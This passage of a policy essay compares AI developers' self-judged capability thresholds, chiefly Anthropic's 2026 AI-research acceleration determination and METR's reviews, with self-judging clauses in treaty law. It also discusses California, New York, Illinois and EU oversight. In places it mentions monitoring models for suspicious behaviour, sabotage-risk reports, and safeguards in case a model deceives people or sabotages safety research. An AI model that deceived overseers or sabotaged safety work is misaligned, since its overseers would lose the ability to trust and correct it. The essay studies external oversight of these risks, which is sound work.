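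OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar structure. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and likewise leaves the response to the company's own governance bodies.

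### Doubt in 2025 and doubt in 2026

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. The company had been able to rule out that its earlier models crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It said it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

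The policy's wording made that decision easier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood that month, a model could keep the weaker safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of more protection. But Anthropic still decided how much protection that meant. Eight days before the release, it had amended its ASL-3 security standard to stop covering attacks by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users getting around the model's safeguards.

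In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to analyse the danger that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, while officially maintaining that the model had not crossed it. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

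### What Anthropic means by doubling

The new policy defined the research threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the models' progress or the researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant the models' progress.

In July Anthropic changed the definition again. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI's help only kept progress steady when it would otherwise slow down, even though AI would then be making a dramatic difference. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

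Under the July text, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if several conditions hold together:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
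- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

If compute growth stays the same, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. In the policy's example, a developer's training compute grows threefold in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its models improve ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which would have taken three years at the old rate.

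Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to reach this threshold. She assumes that progress in algorithms has to run two to three times as fast and depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If computing power does not grow any faster, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, she puts the necessary speed-up at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Her model is very simple and she calls the result very uncertain, but it shows why a company could see its researchers working several times faster and still honestly say it was below the threshold.

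The number two can serve as an objective trigger only if somebody can measure the rate of progress that precisely, and nobody can yet.

### The August report

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

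METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, read both Anthropic's public report and a private version with fewer redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

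METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

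This criticism concerns what Anthropic disclosed more than what it decided. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but it left out the doubt, which was what outsiders most needed to know about a threshold the company was about to meet.

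In May, METR (2026) had also criticized the previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff, and METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR later found. As METR noted, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

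### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic also invited METR to make its own measurement of the acceleration. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

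Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

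Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason if the fear is a race, because publishing methods for faster AI research could intensify one. But the redactions also mean that only people to whom Anthropic gives access can check the determination.

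METR is fairly well placed to resist pressure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its terms have also improved. When METR published an earlier review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto the whole document, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

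### Met by expectation

Anthropic's public position changed within about two weeks, mostly in documents for its share sale. Zinner traces the sequence:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past. The amended filing also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
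- On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November it told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading. The policy allows this kind of determination, since the company need only "observe or expect" the doubling. That wording is sensible because a test score shows how fast research was going when the company built the model, so a developer that waits for the scores will act late.

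However, a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could not publish some material, including forecasts for future models. A forecast can also help a company that would rather not revisit its earlier statements. By relying on one, Anthropic avoided saying whether it had already crossed the threshold in the summer, when METR thought this plausible.

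Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, had concluded four days earlier that the threshold had already been crossed. Her reading of the text is reasonable, but METR's findings do not quite establish her conclusion, and an honest official could have decided either way. The policy concerns capabilities in aggregate, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and its range extends well below a twofold acceleration. But AI may already have been helping with research during METR's baseline period, in which case the acceleration compared with research without AI would be more than twofold.

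In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, its developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is obviously risky. Anthropic did modify this threshold twice in 2026, but it then declared the threshold met, though it could have kept calling the evidence uncertain. That declaration counts somewhat against his first prediction.

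The disclosure is weaker evidence than it seems that the company acted against its own interest. American securities law makes a company liable to investors for materially false statements in an offering document, so its lawyers had reason to prefer an early warning to a late one. News that research is speeding up may also attract buyers for the shares. The regulator does not verify such statements, and the filing's cover notes that no official body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Still, the threat of a shareholder lawsuit is an outside check that the safety policy lacks.

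### What became due

The determination did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow anything, although Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down. Under the policy, the company plans to do the following at this threshold:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by the AI systems themselves;
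- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so;
- report on all this, subject to outside review.

These measures are useful, but Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The more demanding standards, such as security that can withstand the best-resourced attackers, are among the recommendations it will not promise to follow alone.

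Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at the same capability level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched them. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met, and says it will often lack the information to be sure. Neither promise is likely to apply soon, because several developers are close together and none can inspect the others.

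It is also unclear whether the policy requires an outside review. The policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this same threshold. If the threshold counts as met only because of what Anthropic expects, perhaps no existing model is highly capable. The list of plans above includes an outside review regardless, but a footnote describes that list as an overview that adds no separate plans. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides which reading is right. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination and that further reports would follow.

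### What outside law can check

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

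No California official decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A court could decide whether a developer broke its own framework, but if a duty in the framework depends on the company's own determination, a company that hasn't made one has arguably not breached that duty. Anthropic also says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the attorney general would probably have to enforce those documents rather than the policy under which Anthropic made its November determination.

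The rule against misleading statements is more promising because it applies whichever document a company has violated, but the August report shows how hard the rule would be to use. An attorney general could argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" misled the public when the company privately thought that exceeding two was plausible. Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below two and that most of METR's relevant researchers leaned the same way, and it would very likely win.

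New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might find that a developer ignored its framework or kept no evidence for a determination. The prospect of an audit also gives developers a reason to record the reasons for their determinations. But an audit finding does not by itself reverse a determination.

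The European Union comes closest to having an outside judge. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, lets each developer define its own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable, but the developer must justify those choices to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, has since August 2026 allowed the Commission to evaluate a model itself, require measures against a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

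The European Commission can overrule the developer on one threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission may reject a developer's argument that its model is an exception. The Commission cannot overrule a developer's decision about whether its model has crossed a threshold in the company's own framework, but it can assess the danger itself and act on its assessment.

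These powers apply mainly to models on the European market. Anthropic's November determination was about how fast its research will go and about models it has not released, so the Commission might have little to act on until one of those models goes on sale in Europe.

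## How far the comparison between states and AI developers holds

A safety framework and a self-judging clause both leave a decision to a party with a stake in the outcome. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of the two, so this one is untested. Some authors have proposed outside review of developers without drawing on treaty law. For example, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own framework.

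### Excusing a duty and creating one

A treaty exception excuses a state from a duty already in force, so the state must invoke the exception to benefit from it. If Russia had not raised security when Ukraine complained about its transit restrictions, it would probably have lost, because it already had a duty to let the goods through.

A state invokes a self-judging clause to be released from an obligation, whereas a developer takes on an obligation when it finds that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this kind of promise an "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain capability, then the developer must have certain safeguards. The developer doesn't have to do anything extra until it determines that the model has the capability, so it benefits from making no determination.

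When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it decided for itself whether its own framework required certain safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level, in case the model deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts to conclude that the model lacked it, and did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

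OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report published with the model, but it handled similar doubts about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. It activated the cybersecurity safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. It added no extra safeguards for long-range autonomy.

A framework could reverse this by applying the safeguards to every new model unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold. Like Russia, the developer would then be relying on an exception that it has to justify. Anthropic's 2025 policy went some way towards this by treating doubt as a reason for more protection.

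States can also rely on an exception without saying so, at least until somebody complains. But exporters notice when their lorries are stopped at the border, whereas a safeguard that never took effect is invisible to anyone outside the company. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, reduces this problem for public releases by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. For models they use only internally, developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these summaries are confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The public may therefore learn least about the unreleased models that are speeding up AI research.

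### Changing the promise, and answering a breach

Two states have to agree before their treaty changes, whereas a developer can rewrite its framework alone. Electronic Frontiers Australia goes a little too far in arguing that when a company controls its own definitions, outsiders "cannot distinguish genuine safety improvements from reclassification". California requires developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders can compare the old text with the new. But they cannot apply the old definition to the new model, because most of the evidence they would need is inside the company.

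A developer's safety framework is closer to a declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction than to a treaty. A state writes such a declaration alone and can amend it, as Japan did after losing the whaling case. Lauterpacht argued that a self-judging declaration creates no legal obligation, and his argument fits a purely voluntary framework fairly well.

Norway used France's own reservation against it, but AI developers face no similar risk. If a country abuses the trade security exception, its partners can restrict its exports in return, and fear of being copied in this way helped to restrain large trading countries. If a developer skips a safeguard, its rivals can skip theirs too, but this harms the public, not the developer that started it. Copying among developers is therefore more likely to lower everyone's standards than to restrain them. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies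 already define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released.

### Courts, good faith and evidence

A voluntary framework does not name a tribunal, and the duty of good faith in the Vienna Convention binds states, not companies. National law fills part of this gap. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what counts as reasonable practice. A developer that ignored common safety standards and caused harm could therefore lose a lawsuit. But someone generally has to suffer harm before anyone can sue for negligence, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

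California's ban on false or misleading statements can apply earlier. It exempts only statements that are both honest and reasonable, so a developer could break the law by honestly but unreasonably claiming that a model is safe. In that respect, California requires more of a developer than the ICJ required of France.

The penalties are small, however. The California Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to the bill, along with the good-faith exemption. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods, 2025), so the Midas Project could only publicize its accusation against OpenAI, whereas a WTO member that loses trade can bring its own complaint. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

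Developers are in one way more exposed to adverse rulings than powerful states are. The United States can block a WTO panel ruling by appealing it to the Appellate Body, which is no longer functioning, but OpenAI has no similar way to block a ruling by a California court.

Like AI developers, states also hold most of the evidence. The ICJ never saw the 35 volumes that France refused to hand over. More importantly, states and developers differ in which facts are secret. France kept the details of its reasons secret, but the emergency that Russia relied on was public knowledge. An AI developer's files contain the evidence for the trigger itself, at least until the developer releases the model and outsiders can test it. Homewood and colleagues add that even senior managers and directors may not know whether their staff are following the framework.

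### Rivalry instead of survival

Judges give governments leeway on security partly because a wrong ruling could endanger a country. A developer's main pressure is commercial. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading, Anthropic's business depends on the same capability that its research threshold treats as dangerous. A government defending a trade restriction wants to find an emergency, while a developer usually has reason to find that its model has not crossed the threshold.

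In practice states' motives are often commercial too, as Sweden's shoe quotas and the American metal tariffs suggest. And a developer may sincerely believe that the world is safer if it stays ahead of less careful rivals. That reasoning is much like a national security argument and just as convenient for the party making it.

### The 2019 test applied to a developer

Suppose a framework promises strict access controls for any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer tests a new model and announces that the model has not crossed this threshold. A reviewer then tries to apply the approach of the 2019 WTO panel, which looked for an objective trigger, a stated interest and a plausible link.

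The panel's test needs some adjustment before it can apply to AI developers. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and let Russia judge whether its measures were necessary. With an AI developer, the only question is whether the safety threshold has been crossed, so a reviewer who decided that from scratch would leave the developer nothing to judge. The part the reviewer decides has to be something narrower that an outsider can check, such as a test score.

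The framework could include a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles part of the dangerous work. If 10 per cent of beginners complete it without AI, for example, the developer could promise in advance to treat a 30 per cent completion rate with the model's help as a warning mark. Reaching the mark would not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but the developer would have to adopt the safeguards or justify not doing so. The reviewer would check the score and confirm that the developer ran the exercise as promised, on the finished model.

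This step needs a test that the developer fixed before seeing the results. It would miss any danger that the exercise does not cover, and tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, for example, rates models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. According to The Decoder, METR calls its measurements above 16 hours "unstable" and gives no precise estimates in that range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach it. METR's researchers still reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

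Suppose that 16 of 60 beginners, or 27 per cent, succeed with the model's help. This is below the threshold, but with so few participants the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 38 per cent. The developer would need more than 800 participants to reduce the margin of error to plus or minus three points. As in Japan's whaling programme, the choice of sample size largely determines what the study can show.

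The reviewer therefore needs the developer's reasons. The 2019 panel expected a fuller explanation the further a situation was from war. Similarly, a developer should explain more the closer a score is to the threshold. One sentence might be enough for a score of 11 per cent. If the score is 27 per cent, the developer should say why it tested only 60 people, how hard it tried to get the best performance out of the model, and whether any staff disagreed with the finding.

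The reviewer would need records from the time of the decision to check these reasons. California requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from the documents they must publish, but this does not cover test records that never went into such a document.

Even with good records, a reviewer who examines only a developer's reasons can misjudge the risk. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report, which also counted one missing survey answer as a negative. The report therefore gave poor reasons for a conclusion that was probably right. A well-argued report about a dangerous model would be worse, because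 a reviewer who looked only at the stated reasons would approve it.

The last step is to check whether the finding is plausible given the evidence. With 27 per cent of the beginners succeeding, the finding is plausible, so the developer passes. The developer would fail if 60 per cent had succeeded and it had no good explanation, or if it had tested an earlier, weaker version of the model.

A reviewer can judge this only with access to the full results, the staff and preferably the model. Anthropic has voluntarily granted some of this access. In 2025 it showed METR the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. But Brinsa reports that for the 2026 study of research acceleration, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

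The plausibility test would miss honest mistakes and nearly every close case. Anthropic's finding in August that it was just short of its research threshold would have passed, as would the opposite finding. At the WTO, this leniency leaves a trade restriction in place, but with an AI model it leaves out a safeguard, and the resulting harm may be impossible to compensate for.

The 2019 panel reviewed Russia's choices lightly, but it was much stricter about the meaning of Article XXI, which it interpreted for itself. A reviewer who took the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex would decide independently whether OpenAI's framework made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. Settling this requires no secret evidence and little scientific skill. Interpretation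 is therefore the easiest part of the decision to take away from developers, and probably the part where outside review would make the most difference.

### Should developers keep the decision?

The weakness of current tests is a good reason to rely on judgment. A threshold that made sense when a developer wrote its framework may mean little a year later, and a reviewer who enforced it rigidly would sometimes restrict harmless models and sometimes clear dangerous ones. But this does not justify relying only on the judgment of the company that wants to use or sell the model. Tests that are too weak to show that a model is dangerous are usually also too weak to show that it is safe, so the rule for doubtful cases matters more than the test. The drawback of requiring safeguards in doubtful cases is that some harmless models will carry restrictions that hinder users such as ordinary biologists.

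Developers also know their own models best, but a reviewer only needs to know enough to check their work. METR, for example, caught the miscounted survey answer. The shortage of qualified reviewers is a bigger problem. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which is a lot for one nonprofit. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an evaluation organization like METR with a large accounting firm, which would have auditing experience but little knowledge of AI.

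A fair objection to review before every release is that it takes too long. METR's study of Anthropic took about eleven weeks, and a company that releases several models a year could hardly wait that long each time. It could instead release a model with the safeguards in place and remove them if the reviewer accepted that the model was below the threshold. Outsiders could also do some of the work early. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that they verify a developer's safeguards before its models reach the threshold. It gave one framework a score of 25 per cent on this point because the developer promised only to seek expert "input" when it deemed this appropriate, which is itself a self-judging commitment.

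The need for secrecy is harder to dismiss. Homewood and colleagues cite a count by Benaroch (2021) of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data at the bank Capital One. A leak from an AI developer could include the model itself. Rivals could also learn from the details, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's study.

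These are strong reasons against publishing the evidence, but weaker ones against showing it to a reviewer. Companies can log which files a reviewer opens, keep the most sensitive ones in a secure reading room and vet the people involved, as Homewood and colleagues recommend. The public would still have to trust the reviewer. METR said readers of its study had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

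Access should not depend on an invitation, because the developer with the most to hide is the least likely to issue one. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic's full evidence, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) A subpoena could overcome a developer's refusal, but it is a one-off measure, and politicians are not obviously better than auditors at keeping secrets. Giving a technical body a standing right of access would be more useful.

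Stricter review could also lead developers to promise less. Some governments responded to good-faith review by reinforcing their clauses, and a developer can respond more easily, by making its thresholds vaguer or its safeguards weaker. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that companies choose their own safety plan and be honest about it. If the law punishes broken promises but requires no particular promise, cautious developers that write specific frameworks carry most of the legal risk. Outside review of determinations would therefore work much better if the law also set minimum thresholds and safeguards that a developer could not amend. The developer could still make the first determination, since it will usually have the evidence first.
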